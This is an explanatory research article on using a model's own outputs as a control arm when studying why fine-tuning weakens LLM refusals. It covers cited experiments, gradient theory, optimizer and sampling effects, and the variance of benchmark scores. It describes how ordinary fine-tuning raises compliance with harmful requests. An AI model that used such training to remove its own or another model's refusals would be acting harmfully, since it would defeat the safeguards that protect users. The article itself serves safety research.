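# Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs as a control in studies of safety degradation

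## What is the own-output control and what question does it answer?

The own-output control helps researchers find out why a language model becomes less safe after further training. They start with a model whose developer has taught it to refuse harmful requests. The model answers a list of ordinary prompts, and the researchers train a copy of it on those answers. This changes the copy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using only the model's own answers. The researchers train a second copy in the same way on answers from people or another model. If only the second copy begins to comply with harmful requests, the source of the answers matters. If both do, further training of any kind may be enough to make the model less safe.

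Developers fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, to adapt it to a particular task or subject. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection with answers written by an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama-2 fulfilled 16.1%, up from 0.3%. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection with answers written by people, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 23.9% and Llama-2 fulfilled 12.1%.

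The effect persists in two later open models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of each on just 100 Alpaca examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 6.2% to 75.4% on their harmful test requests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3% to 63.6%.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt together with a given answer and adjusts the weights so that the answer becomes more probable. The quantity that the training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

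$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the answer, y_{<t} is the part of the answer before that token, and θ is the model's weights. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model already gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. After each batch of examples, the optimizer moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

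The loss therefore produces the largest gradients where the given answer is least like what the model would have written. *TMS* (2026), a paper on forgetting during fine-tuning, argues that the large updates from correct answers whose wording is improbable under the model can interfere with abilities unrelated to the task.

Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, and many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536.

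Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can match the teacher's full probabilities for each token or learn from text the teacher has written. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that both methods lead to the same objective. SFT on another model's answers is therefore a form of distillation, and SFT on a model's own answers is the simplest form of self-distillation.

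The same post distinguishes on-policy training, which uses text sampled from the student itself, from off-policy training, which uses text from an external source. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means the model as a producer of text. Strictly speaking, on-policy data must come from the current version of the model, so answers that researchers collect in advance are on-policy only until the first training update.

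A model's own outputs can also be off-policy. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "off-model" for the outputs of a different model. In its example, a model is instructed to talk like a pirate. The resulting answers are off-policy for the same model without that instruction, but they are not off-model.

### How researchers measure harmfulness

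To measure harmfulness, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that received a 5.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark with 440 requests in 44 categories. The benchmark's makers trained its judge, a smaller model, on human labels. The judge decides only whether a reply gives substantial help with the request. In the original tests, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

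These rates measure slightly different things, so a rate of 16% on one list can't be directly compared with 16% on the other. A reply can also count as fulfilment even if it is of little use. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, the judge marked a request for insults as fulfilled, but a separate tool gave the reply a toxicity score close to zero.

Chance also affects the harmfulness rate. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the harmfulness rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

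### Two changes at once

A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message, can change how often a model refuses. For each dataset, Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so a change in prompt could not explain their results. The models before and after fine-tuning still differ in two ways.

A model fine-tuned on another writer's text differs from the original in two ways. First, its weights have been updated, which brings in the effects of the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of steps, and possibly LoRA or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Second, the updates have moved the model toward the other writer's wording, length, format and habits. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot separate these two differences, because they always occur together.

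There are reasons to suspect either one. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from Alpaca worse. The data were the same, so the procedure clearly has some influence. But Shenfeld et al. (*RL's Razor*, 2026) found that how much a model forgets depends on how far its outputs have moved from the original model's. They measured this distance on the new task as a KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. If that holds, an update that leaves the outputs unchanged should do little harm.

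Guo and colleagues tested the theory that fine-tuning degrades safety because of a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. They compared random Alpaca examples with examples that had little such conflict. Fine-tuning on either set did substantial damage, so they concluded that the generic drift from harmless fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals. But a different model had written all the answers, so the drift could come from fine-tuning in general or from fine-tuning on text the model didn't write. Testing another selection of Alpaca examples would not settle which.

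### The three arms and the subtraction

The own-output control adds the missing case. It has three arms:

- the starting model, which is the safety-trained model before any of the fine-tuning under study;
- the own-output arm, a copy fine-tuned on answers that the starting model itself wrote, with no extra instruction in its context;
- the other-source arm, a copy fine-tuned on answers to the same prompts by another model or by people.

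In practice the researchers take the prompts of an existing dataset and set its answers aside. The starting model answers each prompt. One copy then trains on these new answers and another on the original ones, with the same settings, and all three models face the same harmful requests and the same judge. Writing H for the harmfulness rate, the total change splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{other}} - H_{\text{start}} = (H_{\text{own}} - H_{\text{start}}) + (H_{\text{other}} - H_{\text{own}})$$

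The first bracket is the change after fine-tuning the model on its own outputs. The second is the additional change when the text comes from another source. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Arm | Who wrote the training answers | Harmfulness rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | no further training | 5% |
| Own-output arm | the starting model | 9% |
| Other-source arm | another model, or people | 33% |

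The total change is 28 percentage points. The first bracket is 9 − 5 = 4 points and the second is 33 − 9 = 24. In this invented example, a seventh of the loss would come from fine-tuning the model in this way at all, and the rest would depend on whose answers were used. If the own-output arm had reached 29%, the parts would be 24 and 4, and we would look for the cause in the training procedure.

The first bracket can also be negative. With the own-output arm at 3%, the parts are −2 and 30, so they can't be treated as shares of the loss.

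Fraser and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3.2-1B and found far more of the damage in the second bracket than in the first. They also saw a spread of nine points between random seeds. That is more than twice the first bracket in the invented example, so a single run of each arm could easily give that bracket the wrong size or sign.

### What the subtraction takes for granted

The equation itself is always true, since the own-output rate cancels out. Reading its two brackets as two causes takes some assumptions.

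The arms must share their prompts and the amount of training. If one copy trains on cooking questions and the other on mathematics, the second bracket mixes the effect of the subject with the effect of the author. Fraser and colleagues advise changing one variable at a time, and point out that datasets of different sizes lead to different numbers of steps when the batch size and number of epochs are the same. Datasets with the same number of examples can still differ in length. Their versions of Dolly and Alpaca had 14,624 pairs each, but Dolly contained more tokens, and fine-tuning on OpenAI's service cost $37.95 for Dolly against $17.42 for Alpaca. The arms are likely to differ in length too, because two writers answering the same prompts seldom write the same amount.

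Training settings can matter more than any of this. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples took it to 75.4% with full fine-tuning and to 2.4%, below its starting value, with LoRA. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure was 44.8%. A study that used LoRA for its own-output arm and full fine-tuning for the other would find a large difference caused by the training setup rather than by who wrote the data.

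Equal settings are hard to guarantee with commercial fine-tuning services. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, its harmfulness rate fell below that of the unmodified model. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot see these safeguards or hold them constant, so models with open weights are better suited to these experiments.

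The last assumption is that the effects add, meaning that updating the model has the same effect in both arms. This can fail because unfamiliar text tends to produce larger updates, and the second bracket then includes some of the effect of updating.

### Other uses of self-distillation

Most work on self-distillation aims to improve a model or keep it from getting worse, not to provide a control, though its methods can look very similar to the own-output control.

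Training a model on its own outputs can change its performance. In the closest related study, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple had models answer about 10,000 programming problems once each. They then trained the models on these solutions with ordinary SFT, without checking whether the solutions were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The procedure is nearly the same as an own-output arm, but Zhang and colleagues also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are, and cut off improbable tokens. They attribute the gain to the way this reshaped the model's probabilities.

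Other researchers use a model's own text to preserve what it can already do. Thinking Machines wanted to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of internal company documents. Training on documents alone cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the data were chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, the score was 79%. Those answers are plain self-distillation, but they were only part of the training data, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training on them alone.

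Training a model on its rewrites of supplied answers is further still from the own-output control. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed Llama-2-7b-Chat the reference answer to each training prompt and asked it to write its own version. On a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of safe replies from 99.8% to 82.1%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten answers lowered it to 87.1%. The model chose the wording, but the content still came from the reference answers, and the researchers kept the original text when a rewrite reached a different final answer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) has a similar design. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote responses that GPT-4.1 had produced, and the student kept more of its score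 on a science test after training on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's.

Even when a model writes all of its own training data, an added instruction can change what it writes, just as a reference answer can. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method for improving safety in which the model answers harmful prompts under an added instruction to refuse, and then trains on the filtered results.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews self-distillation with added context, a fast-growing family of training methods. One copy of the model, the student, answers a problem. A second copy, the teacher, has the reference solution or feedback such as an error message in its context, and assigns its own probabilities to each token of the student's answer. Training then narrows the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Robert and Qader describe the teacher as better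 informed than the student but no stronger.

That extra information is the whole point of the method, and it is also what disqualifies it as a neutral control. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a Qwen model on choosing the right software tool for a request. It solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them with a demonstration in its context. The KL divergence between the informed teacher and the unaided model was 0.68 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). That was little more than half the distance that ordinary SFT on the demonstrations produced, but a model with nothing added to its context is at distance zero from itself. (Shenfeld and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, and so do Yang and colleagues, though the two are different.)

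The treatment can also damage a model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of training with an informed teacher, small Qwen3 models that had already been through SFT produced long, repetitive text on mathematics problems and rarely reached a final answer.

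## What should training on its own outputs do to a model in theory?

On average, the first update from training a model on its own answers should not change its weights. In practice, training still changes the model because each batch moves the weights slightly in a random direction, the optimizer can amplify these movements, and common sampling settings introduce another shift.

### Why the expected update is zero

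Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. SFT moves the weights along the gradient of log p_θ(y | x). If the model itself wrote the answers, the average of this gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$$= \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

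The first line uses the derivative of the logarithm. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 for any weights. Zhang and colleagues at Apple give the same proof for single tokens and call plain training on a model's own samples a fixed point.

A small example shows how the updates cancel on average. Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.90 and otherwise complies, and a single number z, the logit, sets the probability of refusal as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on a refusal raises z by 0.10 times the learning rate, and training on a compliant answer lowers it by 0.90 times the learning rate. Refusals make up 90% of the model's own outputs, so the average change in z is the learning rate times (0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90), which is 0.

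When a model trains on its own outputs, the loss starts above zero because its average equals the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how varied they are. No other model could reach a lower average on fresh answers from the same source, so a high initial loss does not show that the model has something to learn.

The proof only works if the probabilities that produced the answers are the same ones that the training adjusts. In practice this requires the following:

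- The model samples at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities as they are.
- The sampler can pick any token, however improbable.
- The researchers keep every answer.
- The model sees the same context in training as it did when it answered, including any system prompt.
- The model has not changed since it wrote the answers, which is strictly true only at the first step.

The identity also holds for each token, so it still holds when a length limit cuts answers off. Adding an end marker to those cut-off answers breaks it, because the model did not generate that marker.

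### Sampling noise

A batch contains a limited number of answers, so its pushes rarely cancel exactly. The covariance of the batch gradient g, which describes the size and direction of this noise, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g) = \frac{F}{B}, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta\,(\nabla \log p_\theta)^{\top}\big]$$

where B is the number of answers in the batch and F is the Fisher information. In the two-way example F is a single number, 0.90 × 0.10² + 0.10 × 0.90² = 0.09. With 32 answers in a batch, the standard deviation of the gradient is √(0.09/32), or about 0.05. That is half the push from a single refusal, and it is equally likely to come from a batch with too many refusals or too few, give or take a slight skew.

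Schmid and Murray (2026) show in an appendix to *Stochastic learning flow* that F also equals the expected curvature of the loss when the data match the model's own probabilities. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that ordinary training violates this condition. A normal dataset has one fixed label for each input, so the model would match it only by giving that label a probability of 1. Answers freshly sampled from the model do meet the condition at the start of training, because the model is then identical to the source of the data. The objection applies again once researchers reuse the same answers.

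F has one more role. If a small change δ in the weights takes the model away from its starting point θ₀, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta_0+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where a small change in the weights alters the model's answers most, so we can't assume that it mainly affects weights that don't matter. But this F measures sensitivity only for answers to the training prompts, which in an own-output arm are ordinary questions. We can't use it to infer how far the same noise shifts the answers to harmful requests.

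### Fresh, reused and continually updated answers

What happens after the first step depends on where the later answers come from.

Suppose the researchers draw new answers from the frozen starting model for every batch. The average loss is the entropy of the starting model plus the KL divergence from the starting model to the current one. Only the KL term depends on the weights, and it is lowest at the starting point. If noise has moved the weights by δ from that point, the average gradient of the loss is about Fδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the starting model, and gradient descent moves the weights back toward the starting point.

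The weights settle into a cloud around the start, where the noise balances this restoring pull. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) shows that, for a constant learning rate, the size of such a cloud grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size and the curvature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gives an equation for its exact shape. When a model trains on its own answers, the same matrix F determines both the noise and the curvature, so steeper directions have more noise and a proportionally stronger pull. The two effects cancel, and the cloud is equally wide in every direction, a case that *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) also describes. Its variance in each direction is about η/(2B), where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size.

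In a direction with curvature h, the pull takes about 1/(ηh) steps to have its effect, so in flat directions a short run may end long before then. Schmid and Murray find that noise also shifts the centre of the cloud slightly towards flatter regions, as if the loss had an extra term for the product of noise and curvature. They tested their equations on networks with at most a few thousand parameters, so it is unclear how well the equations describe a language model.

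Most own-output arms instead train on a fixed set of N answers for one or more epochs. During the first epoch, every batch is new to the model, so the run behaves like the one with fresh answers. From the second epoch on, the answers repeat, and training moves the model towards the chance features of that sample. If 1,000 answers in the two-way example happened to contain 915 refusals, the best-fitting refusal probability would be 0.915.

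Classical statistics gives the size of this effect. The best-fitting weights differ from the true ones by a random amount with covariance F⁻¹/N. Inserting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{d}{2N}$$

where d is the number of parameters. For the two-way choice, with one parameter and 1,000 answers, that is 0.0005 nats, which is negligible.

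The formula does not work for a language model. With 8 billion parameters and 14,624 answers, the size of the datasets that Fraser and colleagues used, it gives more than 270,000 nats per answer. Even one rank-8 LoRA addition with 65,536 parameters gives 2.2 nats. The derivation assumes far more answers than parameters, so that the data determine a single best fit close to the starting model. A large model can instead memorise the dataset. Each prompt usually comes with one answer, and a perfect fit would give that answer a probability of 1, even if the starting model would have written something else nine times out of ten.

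How far the model goes in this direction depends on when training stops. If we treat the loss as quadratic, a direction counts fully towards d only when its curvature times the learning rate times the number of steps is well above 1. A low learning rate and a single epoch therefore keep the effective number of parameters small, and more epochs increase it. A training loss that falls well below the starting entropy is a sign that the model is memorising.

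In the remaining case, the current model writes new answers before every update. The data are always on-policy, so the expected gradient is zero at every step, whatever the weights are. Since nothing pulls the weights back to their starting values, they follow a random walk. After k steps of plain gradient descent, their covariance is roughly η²kF/B, which keeps growing with k. When a frozen starting model writes the answers, the covariance eventually stops growing.

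*Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses such a walk to measure how uncertain a network's weights are. The walk is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is always its current one. The paper requires step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, so that the walk settles. A constant learning rate violates this condition, and a normal fine-tuning run stops only because the researchers stop it. The same kind of walk occurs across whole rounds of training. In a simple Gaussian example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025), each round with n samples adds 1/n to the variance of the estimated mean.

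These differences are small in short runs, because the pull back toward a frozen model has had little time to act and the model has seen the dataset's random quirks only a few times.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's harmfulness rate even if it is equally likely to make the model more or less inclined to refuse. A refusal probability of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. Raising the logit by 1 increases the probability to 0.96, and lowering it by 1 reduces it to 0.77. If both changes are equally likely, the average falls to 0.86, and the model complies with nearly 14% of harmful requests instead of 10%. The average falls because a refusal probability that is already high can drop much further than it can rise. So a small rise in harmfulness in the own-output arm doesn't prove that the updates pushed the model towards compliance.

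### Adam and weight decay

The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces a small step. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its close variant AdamW, and these optimizers behave differently. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

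where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, m and √v would shrink by the same factor and the step would stay the same, as long as √v remained well above ε. A gradient that consists only of noise therefore still produces sizeable steps.

This example assumes a run of 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate, with v settled so that each gradient has a typical size of 1 after the division. If the gradient always has the same sign, the weight moves one learning rate per step and ends up 1,000 learning rates from its starting value. If the gradient is independent noise, the steps partly cancel and the typical distance is the square root of the number of steps, about 32 learning rates. The averaging in m spreads the effect of each gradient over the following steps but hardly changes the total. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the two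 distances are 0.01 and about 0.0003.

Real gradients mix signal and noise. A signal only 3% as large as the noise would also move the weight by about 32 learning rates over these 1,000 steps. In a longer run, a weaker signal can match the effect of the noise. The signal has to be 10% as large as the noise at 100 steps, but only 1% at 10,000 steps.

The own-output and other-source arms therefore take the same number of training steps, but their weights don't move the same distance. Text from another source differs consistently from the model's own writing, and training on those differences can move the weights much further. If the other-source arm loses more safety, the text may have moved the weights in a particularly harmful direction, or it may only have moved them a long way.

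Adam also changes the directions in which noise moves the weights. With plain gradient descent, noise can't move the weights in a direction that has no effect on the answers to the training prompts, because the gradient in that direction is zero. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which changes the direction of the overall update and can move the weights partly in such directions. Such a change would leave answers to ordinary questions the same but could still affect how the model responds to a harmful request.

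Adam's rescaling also means that the average step is no longer exactly zero. Zhumekenov and colleagues show that dividing the gradient by some factor keeps the expected step at zero if the factor depends only on earlier steps, but Adam's v includes the current gradient. This matters most at the first step, where √v, after Adam's usual correction for starting its averages at zero, equals the size of the current gradient, so the step is one full learning rate up or down. In the two-way example, a batch of 32 answers contains at least 29 refusals about 60% of the time, which moves z up, and fewer about 40% of the time, which moves it down. The average first step is therefore about 0.2 learning rates towards refusal, even though the expected gradient is zero. Many runs start with a very low learning rate, which limits this effect. Gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients,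 has a similar bias towards the model's more common choices.

Since m contains old gradients, the optimizer's state can affect the result of the experiment. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only m from one training run into another. The two models had identical weights and outputs at that moment, but later updates made them diverge. Both arms should therefore start with a fresh optimizer.

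Weight decay also moves the weights, regardless of the data. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay setting of 0.1, the shrinkage adds up to 2 times the learning rate over 1,000 steps, compared with 32 times from noise. Because the shrinkage always goes in the same direction, it would match the movement from noise after about 250,000 steps, far more than in a typical fine-tuning run.

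The effect of weight decay depends on the fine-tuning method. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the weights towards zero and so away from the starting model. In LoRA, it shrinks only the added matrices. Adding zero leaves the starting model unchanged, so here weight decay weakly limits how far the model moves from it.

### How sampling settings create a signal

At sampling temperature T, the probability of a token v becomes

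$$q_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If a single token determines whether the model refuses or complies, a temperature of 0.5 raises a refusal probability of 0.90 to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, raises it to 1.

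The model now trains towards these new values. The expected push on z is the target minus the current probability, which is about 0.09 at temperature 0.5 and 0.10 with greedy decoding. Both exceed the batch noise of 0.05 calculated above, and they keep the same sign until the model gets close to the target. Low temperature favours whichever response is already more likely, whether or not that is a refusal, so a refusal probability of 0.40 would fall to 0.31 at temperature 0.5. In an own-output arm with ordinary prompts, this sharpening mostly affects wording and format, and any effect on refusals is indirect.

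Truncated sampling drops improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Zhang and colleagues split the resulting loss into two parts. One rewards the model for putting all its probability on the kept tokens, and the other adjusts the probabilities among them. Every excluded token receives a downward push equal to its current probability. The push weakens as the token becomes less probable but never quite reaches zero, so training keeps suppressing these tokens.

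The settings also interact. The software that Zhang and colleagues used applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, the sampler in our example keeps both options, because refusal has a probability of only 0.90. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.988, so the sampler drops compliance. The target becomes 1, which neither setting would have caused alone.

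Such a signal can be strong even when most of the answers are useless. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 without truncation, and about 62% contained no extractable code. Training on these answers still raised the model's score on the programming test from 42.4% to 48.1%, though the gain depended partly on truncation at test time. A control arm trained on the model's own outputs, sampled with similar settings, would measure the effects of both the sampler and the weight updates.

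In the ideal case, training and test temperatures multiply. If a model perfectly learns from its own answers sampled at temperature 0.5, it will behave at temperature 1 like the starting model at 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without truncation, the product of the two temperatures predicted performance fairly well (R² = 0.75).

Filtering adds a signal in much the same way. If a rule accepts answer y with probability a(y), the accepted answers follow the model's own probabilities multiplied by a(y), as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) sets out. Write Z for the acceptance rate, the share of answers that pass. The expected gradient over the accepted answers is

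$$\frac{\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,a(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{Z} = \frac{\nabla Z}{Z} = \nabla \log Z$$

Training on filtered outputs pushes the model to produce more answers that pass the filter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a filter that keeps only correct answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that SFT on filtered answers is equivalent, up to a positive factor, to a basic reinforcement learning method with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. For example, discarding all answers above a certain length in effect rewards short ones.

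Training on filtered outputs pushes the model harder when the filter removes more of them. If a single logit sets the acceptance rate Z, the expected gradient on that logit is 1 − Z, which is the fraction of answers removed. The gradient is 0.20 for a filter that removes 20% of the answers and 0.01 for one that removes 1%. Zhang and colleagues dropped only empty answers and single-line stubs, which is close to no filter if such answers are rare.

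Some training code applies a filter of this sort implicitly. If it divides each answer's loss by its length, every token in a short answer counts for more. By the same algebra, the expected gradient raises the average of 1/length, so the model drifts towards shorter answers even though the researchers kept all of them.

The noise shrinks with batch size only if the answers are independent, and resetting the random seed before each prompt correlates them. *Break Step* (2026) analyzes a simple model of repeated training in which all samples share one set of random draws. For a rare choice, the variance is about a thousand times as large as with 2,100 independent samples. Reusing the same draws in every round also adds a bias.

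### Matching the full probabilities

A sampled answer contains one token at each position, but the starting model assigned a probability to every token it could have written there. Researchers can train the copy to match all of these probabilities. For a context s, meaning the prompt and the answer so far, the loss is

$$L_s(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

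The gradient on each token's logit is the copy's probability minus the starting model's. At the start the two are equal, so the gradient is exactly zero for every prompt and token. In the two-way example, both probabilities are 0.90 and the copy doesn't change. Training on sampled answers would instead push the logit of the 0.90 answer up by 0.10 or down by 0.90, depending on the sample, and these pushes would cancel only on average.

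Adam can't magnify a gradient that is exactly zero. The trained copy can then change only through weight decay or technical differences between it and the frozen starting model, such as rounding errors or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Adam may enlarge the rounding errors if they are not far below ε. If something does displace the trained copy, training it to match the frozen model pulls it back.

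Self-distillation with added context uses the same kind of loss. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) block the gradient through the teacher, so only the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's. All the initial signal in their method comes from the cue the teacher sees.

Matching full probabilities is useful for checking the training code, since a noticeable change in the copy points to weight decay or a technical fault. It is less suitable as the own-output arm because it lacks the noise that comes from training on a single token at each position. The other-source arm has this noise, and researchers want to hold it constant between the two arms. Training on sampled answers includes it, and Thinking Machines suggest it as a possible reason why a model got worse in their own test of such training.

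## Does safety hold when a model is trained on its own answers?

Training a model on its own answers weakens its refusals only slightly when harmful requests are plainly worded. Two studies tested this directly, on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. One of them also used requests disguised to get past refusals, and on those requests the 8-billion-parameter model became much less safe.

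### Llama-3.2-1B and its own answers

Fraser and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning lowers safety through catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. They did not expect the model to learn much that was new from Dolly and Alpaca, which contain general questions and answers. But the answers could still differ in content or format from what the model had seen before, and the resulting updates might weaken its refusals.

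To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the questions from both datasets. Each dataset had 14,624 pairs and excluded all safety-related questions. They loaded the model in 4-bit precision and used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64 for five epochs, or about 1,140 steps. They trained with five random seeds for each dataset and saved a copy after every epoch, which produced 50 versions of the model. Each version answered the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0.7.

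On both sets of questions, the model trained on its own answers was far less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. On the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than the starting model after one epoch but slightly less safe after more training. The paper reports these results in a graph and in words but doesn't give the values, so we can't say exactly how many percentage points came from each part of the change.

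Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage is related to the "newness" of the training content, and that content, format or both are the main driver. The first conclusion is well supported for their setup. Both arms used the same quantization, LoRA settings and optimizer, so these can't have caused most of the damage on their own. But the experiment doesn't separate content from format, and it provides little evidence about other training settings. The comparison also covers only one small model, because Mistral-7B was trained only on the original answers.

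### Which model was it, and who wrote the other answers?

It is unclear which versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B the researchers used. They describe their models as instruction-tuned, but their links for these two lead to versions without instruction tuning. Meta and Mistral put "Instruct" in the names of their instruction-tuned versions.

This matters because a model without instruction tuning could produce much the same results even if it never had any safety training to lose. Such a model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a harmful request by rambling or adding more questions, which the judge would count as not fulfilling the request. Training on Dolly or Alpaca would teach the model to answer what it is asked, and its harmfulness rate would rise sharply. The rate would stay low after training on its own rambling, because that would not teach it to answer. The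 experiment with larger Llama models described below avoids this problem because it used the Instruct versions.

The paper also doesn't give the temperature or other sampling settings used to generate Llama's training answers. Training on answers sampled at a temperature below 1 would have sharpened the model's probabilities, making it behave at test time as if the temperature were lower. Fraser and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama models were on average less harmful at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Sharpening could explain the slight safety gain after one epoch on Dolly, if its effect carried over from ordinary questions to harmful ones.

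Fraser and colleagues call the original answers in both datasets human-written, but Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) reports that those in Alpaca came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The Dolly experiment therefore compares a model's own answers with those of people, while the Alpaca experiment compares them with those of another model. Training on the model's own answers was much safer in both cases, so the damage isn't specific to human writing. Because the questions also differ between the datasets, comparing the Dolly and Alpaca results would not show whether people or models write the more damaging answers.

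### How much do the scores vary?

Fraser and colleagues measured how much the harmfulness rate changes for reasons unrelated to the training data. They first tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7. The scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the starting models.

They then compared the five seeds. The largest spread was for Llama trained on the original Dolly answers, from 0.73 to 0.82, or about 40 of the 440 requests. Some of that spread comes from randomness in the replies, which were sampled at temperature 0.7, rather than from the training. If every reply were an independent draw with a 78% chance of being harmful, the highest and lowest of five tests would typically differ by about 4.6 points. So randomness in the replies could account for up to about half of the nine points.

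Temperature affected the results for Llama but had no noticeable effect for Mistral. Even for Llama, the ranges at temperatures 0 and 0.7 overlapped so much that a researcher who fine-tuned only one model at each temperature might have reached the opposite conclusion.

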